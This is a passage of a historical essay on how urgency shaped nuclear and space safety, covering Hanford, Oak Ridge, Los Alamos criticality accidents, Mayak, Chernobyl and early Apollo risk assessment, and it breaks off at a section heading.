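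The reactor's recovery suggested to Wheeler that something was absorbing neutrons and then disappearing on its own. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, he recalled inferring from the timing that a radioactive isotope was decaying into a neutron-absorbing one, and finding a pair that fit, iodine-135 and xenon-135, on a wall chart. About 6% of fissions lead to iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of under seven hours. The xenon then decays with a half-life of about nine hours. Physicists measure a nucleus's ability to capture neutrons as a target area, in units called barns. Babcock said the largest value then known was about 50,000 barns, and xenon-135's was about 3.5 million.

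At a steady power level, the number of neutrons lost to xenon for each fission is

L = y × c / (d + c)

where y is the share of fissions that produce xenon, about 0.06; d is the rate at which xenon decays; and c is the rate at which it captures neutrons, which rises with the reactor's power. Near zero power, c is tiny and almost nothing is lost. At very high power, L approaches 0.06. A fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, so in the worst case the reactor loses about 2.4% of them, more than Hanford's whole surplus. The tests that the designers relied on had all taken place at low power, where the problem barely existed.

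The remedy was to load more uranium. Bankoff writes that the reactor settled at steady power with about 1,950 tubes in use, which used up nearly all of DuPont's margin.

He thinks that a smaller reactor might not have worked at all, and that the war in the Pacific would have gone very differently. Babcock's estimate is more modest. Without the extra tubes, he thought, the reactor would at first have made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250, so one reactor would have needed about 60 days instead of 24 to make the 6 kilograms for a bomb. On either view, the week prevented a loss far greater than the day people had feared losing.

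The tubes mainly protected production, but DuPont was also careful about accidents. *Evolution of the Hanford Graphite Reactor Technology* (Toffer, 1989) describes three separate ways to shut down the first reactors, and cooling pumps with heavy flywheels that kept water moving if the power failed. DuPont also had reasons to think beyond the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1986)*, Wheeler recalled an executive dictating notes on the previous day's work because colleagues expected endless investigations if the project failed. Wheeler's job included looking "under the bed" for things others had overlooked. Assigning someone to look for missed problems may have mattered as much as the company's caution.

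### What Oak Ridge did not know

Groves wanted each worker to know only what the job required, a policy called compartmentalization. Most of the thousands of people who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge did not know what it was for. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store together.

They were wrong about uranium in water. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. A bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than 1 kilogram can be enough in solution. The resulting burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though it would not be a nuclear explosion. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit from Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, to deal with it.

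Feynman described the meeting thirty years later. Oppenheimer had told him that if the army refused to let him explain how neutrons worked, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The senior officer thought for a few minutes and gave permission. Engineers then spaced out the containers and changed the plant's design. Feynman liked a good story and may have embellished this one, but it would explain why the army relaxed its secrecy. Oppenheimer's message meant that the officer had to either share the secret or take responsibility for an accident himself.

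### After the German threat disappeared

In November 1944, American investigators reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a prominent German nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, their scientific leader, concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. He told an officer that the United States would not need to use its own. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

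Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, asked to leave when he heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He refuted much of their file, and they let him go on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why. His colleagues therefore had no chance to consider his argument. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist known to have quit because the German effort had ended.

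Work on the bomb sped up after Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than in that period. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes the change from a weapon meant to deter Hitler to one for use on Japan as mission creep that secrecy concealed. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy. The daily deaths in the Pacific war were still a reason to hurry, but a different one from the original, and few of the project's roughly 125,000 workers had a chance to consider it.

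Some in Chicago tried to influence how the bomb would be used. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, had joined the project on the understanding that he could give his views on the subject to someone senior. On June 11, 1945, his committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but was unable to see the secretary of war, whose advisers had already recommended on June 1 that the bomb be used on Japan without warning. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton considered a demonstration and replied on June 16 that it knew of none likely to end the war. There were serious objections to the idea. The physicist Enrico Fermi, for example, told Babcock that the country had only two bombs. But Franck's committee was also asking officials to reverse a decision, which is harder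 than influencing one before it is made.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to look into the bomb in 1939, then wrote a petition asking Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy scientists signed the version of July 17. Szilard sent it through official channels, as Compton advised, and Groves held it until August 1. Truman was abroad and almost certainly did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on August 6. The army then classified it. Because Szilard was difficult, Groves had already had him followed and, in 1942, had drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, which the secretary of war refused to sign.

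Wheeler and Segrè had also brought bad news, but theirs helped the project to finish, whereas Franck, Szilard and Rotblat were questioning its purpose.

### Was the race a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI risk, argues that the Allied rush to build a bomb rested on an error. Germany decided against a crash program in June 1942 because its experts did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war and it needed the workers and materials elsewhere. On Belfield's account, the Allies were racing nobody and may have brought nuclear weapons into the world a decade early. He adds that Heisenberg could not guarantee that a bomb would leave the atmosphere intact. Hitler heard of this worry, but according to Nautilus, it did not determine Germany's decision.

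The facts about Germany are right, but the dates weaken the charge against those who began the project. Roosevelt approved it eight months before Germany rejected the idea, so a spy could not yet have discovered a German decision. Even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a strong reason to start. Belfield himself grants that the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew. His figure of ten years is also a guess.

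The argument gets stronger later in the war. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb. Given the stakes, Groves had some excuse for remaining unconvinced until the evidence from Strasbourg, but very little after that. Nobody had decided in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough to slow the work, and the evidence changed almost nothing when it arrived. The choices about fallout at Trinity came more than two months after Germany's surrender, so fear of a German bomb cannot excuse them.

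### Two deaths after the war

Japan announced its surrender on August 15, 1945. Six days later, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, went back to his laboratory after dinner to work alone, against the rules. He was stacking heavy bricks, which reflected neutrons back into the metal, around a ball of plutonium to find out how close it would come to a chain reaction. His instruments showed that one more brick would be too many, and as he pulled that brick away he dropped it onto the pile. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

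Los Alamos set up a committee to review such experiments and required at least two people to be present, but it still let experimenters assemble the parts by hand. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin, who had kept Daghlian company in the hospital, was showing a colleague a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He lowered a metal shell over it and held the last gap open with a screwdriver instead of the spacers that would have stopped the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the shell away, probably saving some of the seven others in the room, and died nine days later.

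Slotin's demonstration was not urgent. The plutonium was due for a test in the Pacific that summer, but using the spacers would have taken only moments. Working by hand had made some sense in early 1945, when building remote controls might have delayed the bomb, and the habit seems to have continued after that reason was gone. Slotin's temperament is another possible explanation. He was known for his nerve, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way. But his colleagues watched him do it, and the new rules allowed it. He had reportedly done the experiment about a dozen times, but so few successes were poor evidence that the method was safe.

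After his death, Los Alamos banned assembly by hand. When the experiments resumed, the operators worked by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

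## Soviet nuclear work, 1945 to 1986

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and Stalin wanted to end that monopoly as fast as possible. He put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led a small program since 1943, remained the scientific head. Kurchatov (1946), in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov*, recorded that Stalin wanted the work done on "a Russian scale", regardless of cost.

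Many of the people who did the work believed the country's survival depended on it. The engineer Boris Brokhovich joined the plutonium complex while it was under construction and later became its director. His Russian memoir opens with an epigraph that calls duty to the motherland the highest moral duty. In *The Tragedy of I. V. Kurchatov*, Brokhovich (1997) had no doubt that the Soviet Union would be the next target after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States did not attack during its four years of nuclear monopoly, but Soviet leaders could not have known that in advance.

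### Deadlines at Mayak

The complex, later called Mayak, stood near Kyshtym in the southern Urals. A reactor turned some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, a radiochemical plant dissolved the spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and a third plant shaped it into bomb parts. Prisoners and conscripted soldiers did much of the building work. In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the biologist Zhores Medvedev counts 20,376 prisoners there at the end of 1947.

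Stalin wanted the reactor at Mayak running by November 7, 1947, the thirtieth anniversary of the revolution, although officials had approved its outline design only in April 1946. When construction fell behind, Beria visited and replaced the general in charge. Efim Slavsky became plant director that July and lost the post in November, after the deadline had passed. Managers at Mayak therefore knew they could lose their jobs for missing a deadline.

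The reactor reached full power in June 1948 and needed an emergency shutdown within a day. Cooling water had failed in one channel, and the uranium had fused to the surrounding graphite. Engineers could not drill it out, and nobody knew whether running the reactor in that state would set the graphite on fire. Beria kept asking when there would be plutonium. Kurchatov decided to run the reactor at full power with the blocked channel uncooled, and Brokhovich writes that the channel glowed brightly.

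A second channel fused in July. By August 1949 the reactor had five fused channels that crews had only partly cleared. Engineers did not discover until then that the main cause of the first blockages was valves left open because of a design fault. Kurchatov understood that the first restart was a gamble. The later restarts look more like the normalization of deviance, since each month without a fire made the next blocked channel easier to accept.

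### Saving the uranium

The aluminum tubes that held the fuel were also corroding and leaking water into the graphite. According to *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011), each leak stopped the reactor for up to ten hours while air dried it out. By January 1949 there were so many leaks that the leaders decided to shut the reactor down and replace every tube.

First they had to get the fuel out. The safe way was to drop the small uranium cylinders, called slugs, from the bottom of the tubes into a pool of water, as the designers had intended, and then send them for processing. But the fall could damage their thin casings and make the slugs useless for a second run, and the country had no spare load. The reactor held about 150 tonnes of uranium, and by Medvedev's figures the Central Asian mines had yielded enough ore for only about 25 tonnes of metal in 1947 and perhaps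 twice that in 1948. The alternative was to pull the slugs up into the hall above the reactor, sort them by hand and put the good ones back.

Medvedev quotes a Russian history of the project that describes the choice as "whether to save the people, or to save the uranium load". Beria, Kurchatov and two other leaders chose the uranium. This is close to the best kind of evidence for linking a loss of safety to a national mission, although the wording dates from 1995, not from a 1949 document.

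The crews lifted out about 39,000 slugs in 39 days. Slavsky, who had stayed on as chief engineer, recalled that all the male staff took part, along with thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov went into the hall and inspected slugs one by one. A film badge in the Mayak museum shows that he received 42 roentgens in one day. Medvedev thinks that radiation shortened Kurchatov's life, which is plausible but impossible to establish from one death at 57.

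Brokhovich remembers the work as less heroic. Men fished for slugs with suction cups on strings and carried them out in buckets of water. They earned a fixed sum per slug, so whoever took the most radiation earned the most, and management afterwards halved the rate. He says these slugs were fresh, with at most 65 microcuries each, whereas Medvedev describes fuel that had been in the reactor for five months and was hotter than boiling water. Brokhovich's figure is probably wrong. At that level, all 39,000 slugs together would have held less than 3 curies, which could hardly explain the "wildly" high exposures he reports.

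The decision probably did little to speed up the first bomb. Diakov estimates that the reactor made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948, and a bomb needed about 6. Even with heavy losses in an untried chemical process, the fuel irradiated by January may well have held enough. But nobody could be sure of that at the time, and a reactor without fuel would have delayed every later bomb. Waiting before sorting the fuel would have been a less disruptive precaution. Mayak normally left spent fuel under water for several weeks so that the shortest-lived radioactive substances could decay, and a similar pause would presumably have lowered the doses a good deal.

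The reactor restarted on March 26, 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29.

### What the workers received

Soviet rules of 1948 set the same daily radiation limit as the Manhattan Project's tolerance dose, which adds up to about 30 rem a year. (The rem measures radiation by its effect on the body, and for gamma rays it is close to the roentgen.) Today's international limit is an average of 2 rem a year.

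Researchers have since reconstructed the doses of 22,377 people who started work at Mayak's main plants between 1948 and 1982. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* (Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues, 2018) gives yearly average doses for the whole group, and Medvedev gives the 1951 average for the radiochemical plant.

| Workers and year | Average external dose (rem a year) | Compared with the 1948 limit | Compared with today's limit |
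|---|---|---|---|
| Radiochemical plant, 1951 | 113 | 3.8 times | 56 times |
| All main plants, 1951 | 30 | Equal | 15 times |
| All main plants, 1960 | 5 | One-sixth | 2.5 times |
| All main plants, after 1980 | 0.8 | Under 3% | 40% |

Conditions at the radiochemical plant were worse than the 1951 average for all the plants suggests. Pipes and valves made for ordinary chemical works leaked there, and repair crews had to work beside highly radioactive solutions. According to official figures quoted by Medvedev, doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the complex was establishing plutonium production. Most must have had the chronic form, which develops over months or years, because the cohort studies list only 43 workers with the acute form.

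Film badges also missed the plutonium that people breathed in. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that intake was highest from 1949 to 1958, when workers had no individual respirators, although Medvedev dates the first respirators to 1952. *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* reports that the plant began measuring plutonium in workers' bodies only in the 1960s.

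Prisoners are largely absent from these numbers because nobody gave them radiation badges. In 1951 doctors treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench in contaminated soil beside the radiochemical plant. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose.

### Doctors who could move people

One of those doctors was Angelina Guskova, a young neurologist who had come to Mayak in 1949. She and her colleagues, among them Grigory Baisogolov, examined workers regularly, looked for early signs such as falling blood counts, and arranged for overexposed workers to be moved to jobs with less radiation. This was the closest thing Mayak had to a safety review with consequences. Brokhovich writes that by 1952 the doctors had temporarily removed 75% of the radiochemical plant's process and repair staff.

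The doctors could transfer workers but could not stop the plant, so managers replaced those workers with others. If a repair exposes its crew to 100 rem in total, five fitters can take 20 rem each and perhaps none will fall ill, but the total exposure is the same. Transfers almost certainly saved lives, since acute illness depends on how much radiation one person receives. They did much less to reduce total exposure, which probably determines how many cancers develop later.

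By the early 1950s even double staffing was not enough. Mayak sent Moscow letters and telegrams saying that people could not work in such conditions, and closing the radiochemical plant came under discussion. That would have halted the whole complex, and according to Brokhovich, Beria would not allow it. In February 1952 a commission under the chemist Iosif Starik concluded that conditions could not improve soon. It recommended extra benefits for the main occupations and technical measures that the plant largely failed to carry out.

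Doses fell gradually after 1953. Stalin's death that March and Beria's loss of power in June helped, as did better equipment and more experience, but the studies do not separate their effects. The doctors probably also contributed, without planning to, because removing three-quarters of a workforce made radiation a threat to production, which Moscow cared about.

### The Techa and the tank

The radiochemical plant purified its waste about a hundred times less well than its designers had planned. The steel tanks could not hold all of it, so the plant poured the rest into the Techa, a small river. Between 1949 and 1956 the river received about 3 million curies, nearly all of it before the end of 1951. (A gram of radium has a radioactivity of about one curie.)

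*Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that about 124,000 people lived along the Techa and the rivers it feeds, and that nobody warned them about the contamination. Some 28,000 lived in villages on the Techa itself, where many people drank the water, fished in it and gave it to their cattle. In Metlino, 7 kilometers downstream, the 1,200 residents received an average of 140 rem, while the men in the Mayak cohort averaged 54 rem over their careers. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the Metlino villagers evidently received higher doses than many of the plutonium workers.

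A survey in the summer of 1951 revealed the contamination, and by September the plant was sending its waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. Officials were far slower to protect the people living along the river. They moved about 7,500 people between 1953 and 1960, and some villages did not get safe wells until 1956. Researchers later found 37 cases of leukemia among the exposed villagers, compared with an expected 14 to 23. Kuznetsov, in *The Classified Disease*, writes that residents learned of the contamination only decades later. Telling people to stop drinking from the river would not have reduced plutonium production, so urgency cannot explain why officials did not warn them.

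The worst single accident happened on September 29, 1957. Mayak kept its most radioactive waste in buried steel tanks, which needed constant cooling because the waste gave off heat. Some of the instruments had failed, and radiation kept repair crews away from them. The tanks had also risen as their contents evaporated, which broke seals and contaminated the cooling water. The plant could not clean that much water, so its operators began cooling the tanks only from time to time. The cooling failed in one tank without working instruments, and the waste dried out, heated to about 350°C and exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT.

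The 1957 tank explosion at Kyshtym released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Roughly 90% fell close to the tank, and the wind carried the remaining 2 million curies across three provinces, where about 270,000 people lived in the contaminated area. Officials evacuated the nearest villages within days and moved about 10,000 people in all over the next year and a half. Rabl (2012) notes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that officials made no official statement about the evacuation orders. A Chelyabinsk newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. In 1976 Medvedev, by then in exile, told Western readers about the accident. The Soviet government did not confirm it until 1989.

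Brokhovich traces the explosion to the staff shortages of the early 1950s, when maintenance suffered. By 1957 the American monopoly had been over for eight years, but the pressure continued. Rabl writes that after the first bomb, Moscow demanded more and more bombs in less and less time.

### Kapitsa's letters

Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, sat on Beria's committee in 1945. He had long written frank letters to Soviet leaders, and during the purges of the 1930s he had helped save several arrested scientists. On October 3 he told Stalin that it was time for "men like Comrade Beria" to learn more respect for scientists, and asked to leave the project.

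Stalin did not answer, so Kapitsa wrote again on November 25. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He wanted to concentrate on one cheaper route instead of pursuing many methods at once. He also proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. That would have given scientists something close to an independent technical authority, although Kapitsa wanted it to get better bombs and did not mention safety.

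Stalin released him from the committee in December. In August 1946, after a hostile commission attacked his method of producing oxygen for industry, he also lost his oxygen department and his institute. He spent the following years doing small experiments at his country house.

Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that Kapitsa's offers to resign may have been a bid for more control over the bomb project, rather than the refusal to build the bomb that popular accounts describe. In his letters, Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for the project but lacked the power to run it his way. This reading is persuasive because he had won control of the oxygen program with very similar letters in 1943. He may also have been wrong about how to run the project, since Kurchatov's parallel approaches protected it if one of them failed.

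### Sakharov's objections

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected to atmospheric testing itself. In 1958 he estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people, through small radiation doses spread over the whole world and thousands of years. The figure depends on the assumption that even tiny doses cause some harm.

In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that he would resume nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would help the United States and endanger the test ban talks. At dinner, in front of everyone, Khrushchev told Sakharov to leave politics to the politicians and said that he himself would be unfit for office if he listened to such people. Sakharov went back to work and helped design the largest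 bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

Sakharov's objection in 1962 was much narrower. Two rival laboratories had built very similar bombs, and he argued that testing both would kill people for nothing. He appealed to Slavsky, the former Mayak engineer who was by then the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, and then telephoned Khrushchev. The second test went ahead, and Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he put his head on his desk and wept.

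Andrei Sakharov kept his post and in 1962 received his third medal as a Hero of Socialist Labor. The state barred him from secret work only in 1968, after his essay on peace and political freedom appeared abroad. It exiled him to the city of Gorky in 1980.

Both men were useful to the state and wrote privately to the person at the top. Kozhevnikov adds that Kapitsa kept to science and science policy, and that political critics under Stalin disappeared almost as soon as they spoke. Kapitsa also had some luck, since he got his laboratory back after Beria's arrest in 1953 and his institute in 1955. A prisoner at Mayak had none of these protections. The police shipped thousands of released prisoners and soldiers to remote mines near Magadan so that they could not reveal where they had worked.

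### How much was urgency?

*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high exposures at Mayak to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, which is partly right for plutonium in the lungs but not for gamma rays. The state had a written limit for gamma exposure in 1948, and exposures at the radiochemical plant were almost four times that limit in 1951. Most workers didn't know how harmful the materials were, and the historian Kate Brown writes that security officials kept them from finding out.

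Forced labor made it easier to send people into danger, since prisoners could not quit and nobody counted their doses. But paid staff and Kurchatov himself also received enormous doses, which suggests that the leaders would have unloaded the reactor by hand even without prisoners.

The American plutonium plant at Hanford is roughly comparable to Mayak. It used similar technology, also began as a secret crash program, and produced plutonium for the same arms race, yet its workers received far smaller radiation doses. Urgency alone therefore does not explain Mayak's record. But Hanford also had more uranium, richer suppliers and a contractor that could refuse, so the difference in doses cannot be attributed to dictatorship alone.

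Dictatorship best explains why nobody outside the project could intervene. Villagers along the Techa River had no newspaper, court or opposition politician to turn to. But the Soviet Union was still a dictatorship in 1960, when workers' average doses had fallen by more than 80%, so its rulers could protect them when they chose to.

Urgency matters most in the decisions that sacrificed people's safety for plutonium: running the reactor with fused channels, saving the uranium load and keeping the radiochemical plant open. In each case stopping would have cut output, and Beria was asking about output. Brown also blames attempts to save money, which is hard to reconcile with Stalin's promise to Kurchatov. Perhaps Moscow spent freely on whatever brought the bomb closer and tried to save on everything else.

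### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

Secrecy continued after the emergency and spread to civilian power. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began building large power reactors called RBMKs, which used graphite and water, as Mayak's first reactor had. Nikolai Dollezhal was the chief designer of both. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who had taken over Kapitsa's institute in 1946, was the RBMK's scientific head.

The RBMK reactor had two dangerous flaws. Its cooling water absorbed neutrons, while its graphite kept the chain reaction going. If the water boiled away, fewer neutrons were lost and the power could rise, which boiled more water. The control rods also had graphite sections below the parts that absorbed neutrons. When operators lowered the rods from their highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power there.

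On November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were raising the power of an RBMK after a shutdown when part of the core overheated and a fuel channel burst. Investigators recognized that the reactor was hard to control with few rods in the core, but the designers made only limited changes. Leningrad belonged to Slavsky's secretive weapons ministry and Chernobyl to the ministry of energy, and operators at Chernobyl never learned what kind of accident it was or what had caused it. In 1983, tests at two plants, including Chernobyl, confirmed the problem with the rods. The designers promised changes but had not made them by 1986.

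On the night of April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor was testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to raise it again. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within months, most of them in a Moscow hospital where Guskova led the treatment.

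At Chernobyl, the habit of hiding faults from the people who had to work with them, inherited from the bomb program, mattered more than time pressure. There was some pressure to finish the test because the next planned shutdown was a long way off, but nobody there was racing a rival.

### Who lacked a safety culture?

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation explained the Chernobyl accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and put most of the blame on the operators. The agency's safety advisers, known as INSAG, largely accepted this account. Their report that September, INSAG-1, introduced the term "safety culture" for what had been missing, so the term at first mainly concerned the control room operators.

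Soviet investigators then published much more about the design, and the advisers revised their view in INSAG-7, published in 1992. It gave far more weight to the control rods and to the way power tended to rise as water boiled. It also withdrew some charges against the operators. INSAG-1 had said, for example, that they broke a rule against running at low power, but no such rule existed at the time. They had still left too few rods in the core and changed the test plan without proper review. But the designers had not told the operators that the number of rods was critical to safety, so their instructions did not explain it.

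INSAG-7 kept the term "safety culture" and extended it from the plant to the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear power. In 1987, before INSAG-7 was published, a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each in a labor camp, while none of the reactor's designers stood trial.

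## Apollo up to the fire of 1967

Unlike the bomb programs, Apollo ran in public, and its own government had chosen the deadline. The Soviet Union put the first human in orbit in April 1961. On May 25 President Kennedy asked the country to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". He added that "it will be an entire nation" making the trip, because everyone would have to work for it. *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history of how NASA planned the landing, describes the speech as a challenge to rebound from second place in the space race. At first, engineers at NASA's Langley center could not believe he meant to do it in under nine years.

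The speech appealed to both urgency and dominance. But no enemy would have attacked if the landing had slipped to 1971, so a delay would mainly have hurt national prestige, which is very hard to weigh against the value of a test.

### How the date entered the schedule

George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in the fall of 1963. Rocket engineers usually tested a new rocket one stage at a time, so that they could trace a failure to the newest part. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told them to fly "all-up" as early as possible. The first Saturn V, the Moon rocket, would fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top. The official schedule put a crew on the seventh Saturn V, in April 1968, but a crew could fly on the third if the first two flights succeeded.

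Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers considered all-up testing extremely risky. According to Lambright (1998), in *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management*, Mueller prevailed because it seemed the only way to keep to the lunar timetable. The first all-up Saturn V flew successfully, uncrewed, in November 1967. The second, also uncrewed, shook so violently in April 1968 that a crew would have had to abort. All-up testing endangered astronauts because so few flights might precede theirs. A rocket that fails one time in four still has a 56% chance of passing two tests in a row.

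Mueller also had a financial reason to hurry. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, reports that he argued a slower pace meant paying the workforce for longer. He told NASA's centers to finish today's work today "and some of tomorrow's work also", though he did not want them to sacrifice reliability. Some of this pressure would probably have existed without a Soviet rival.

The schedule affected reliability work too. In *Reliability Engineering at GE Apollo Support Department*, Miller recalls that his last assignment before leaving the department in 1966 was to find anything that might delay the launch of the landing mission. The assignment made sense because a Moon launch has to fit a limited window, but it meant ranking faults by the delay they could cause.

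### "Less than 5 percent"

NASA began Apollo with numerical risk targets. A post in the Straight Dope message board discussion *Apollo 11's chance of failure* gives them as a 1 in 100 chance of a failed mission and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew. A message board is a weak source, but the post cites a 1996 paper by J. R. Fragola, who wrote about NASA's risk management. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) also draws on Fragola's work and confirms that NASA at first compared its risk estimates with safety benchmarks.

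The same post gives estimated chances of success for the main parts: 88% for the Saturn V, 90% for the command module, where the crew lived, and 95% for the lunar module, which would land. The mission needed all three to work, so the chances multiply:

0.88 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.75

That means one mission in four would fail. To meet the target of one failure in 100 missions, each part would have needed a success rate of about 99.7%.

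Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes a better-known and much grimmer NASA assessment, which put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The agency's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm", and NASA gave up numerical risk assessment. If this account is accurate, the administrator suppressed a safety estimate to protect a national mission.

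The evidence for that version is thin. The quotations appear to come from a 1989 *IEEE Spectrum* article that relied on interviews and gave no references. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* still lists the article as a reference, but a NASA guide for managers introduces the story with "Legend has it".

There is much better evidence that NASA turned away from quantitative risk assessment. A NASA overview (2018) reports that the agency believed its Apollo estimates were too high and went without such assessment until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Richard Feynman quoted NASA officials who contrasted numerical probability with the engineering judgment used in crewed programs. But NASA did not stop assessing risk altogether. Rice's *Apollo Experience Report* includes excerpts from a risk assessment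 for Apollo 16, which flew in 1972.

NASA's motive for rejecting the risk estimates is harder to establish. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, analysts who were unsure how often a part would fail used deliberately pessimistic figures, and the pessimism compounded across the mission. If a mission has 30 steps that must all work, and each has a 99% chance of success, the mission has a 74% chance. If a cautious analyst enters 90% for each step, the result is 4%. NASA may therefore have rejected the estimates because they were wrong as well as alarming.

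The later record suggests that the 5% figure was far too low, at least for the spacecraft that finally flew. Six of Apollo's seven attempts at a landing succeeded. A record at least that good would happen about 45% of the time if each attempt had a 75% chance of success, but only about once in ten million times if each had a 5% chance.

Better probability estimates would probably not have prevented the fire of 1967. Analysts can only estimate the probability of a hazard that somebody has listed, and NASA had not listed a fire during a ground test of an unfueled rocket.

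### Warnings about oxygen

Apollo crews were to breathe pure oxygen in space at 5 pounds per square inch (psi), about a third of normal air pressure. A mixture with nitrogen would have reduced the fire hazard, but it could have given astronauts the bends if the cabin lost pressure quickly. On the ground, technicians filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. The cabin then held more than five times as much oxygen per cubic foot as ordinary air does.

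Specialists had published warnings about the danger of fire in pure oxygen. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from NASA's history of its Florida launch center, describes two from 1964. Emmanuel Roth, who reviewed the research on cabin atmospheres for NASA, warned that most fabrics, even supposedly flameproof ones, would burn in pure oxygen. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, wrote in a journal that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad" and that nobody knew how to fight a fire in pure oxygen. Between 1964 and 1966, oxygen fires broke out at an Air Force base, a Navy diving unit and a company laboratory in California.

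NASA had commissioned Roth's study, and Hendel worked for the contractor. Nobody silenced either man, but neither was responsible for approving launch-pad tests, and the people who approved them kept using pure oxygen.

### The Phillips Report

By late 1965, North American was behind schedule on both the spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V. General Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, took a team to the company's factory and sent its president, Lee Atwood, a harsh assessment that December. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) attributes the visit to North American's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo required. The first crewed spacecraft was more than a year late. The team also found poor workmanship, many defects that company inspectors missed and NASA inspectors caught, and "delayed and compromised" test programs.

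The report was mainly about schedule, cost and management. It treated bad workmanship largely as a source of rework, and warned that weak testing would leave NASA without qualified spacecraft for the landing. In a separate letter, which NASA has published with the report, Mueller demanded immediate action "to meet the national objectives of the Apollo Program". He also wrote that NASA had already left several subsystems out of one early spacecraft and canceled seven other test and flight craft, partly to relieve the schedule.

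Still, some of the advice would have improved safety if North American had followed it. The report called it unsatisfactory to ship hardware with thousands of hours of work left, and told the company to finish everything at the factory. When Phillips returned in April 1966, he thought North American was moving in the right direction.

Congress did not hear about Phillips's review until after the fire. In February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale asked NASA officials about the report, and one replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." In May the same officials called the review "an extraordinary effort". Mondale's account appears in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), which notes NASA's testimony that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center also sees little direct connection. Two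 other senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, were less sure, because the spacecraft that burned was on the production line when the review team visited and nobody had found the exact source of the fire.

### An unfinished spacecraft

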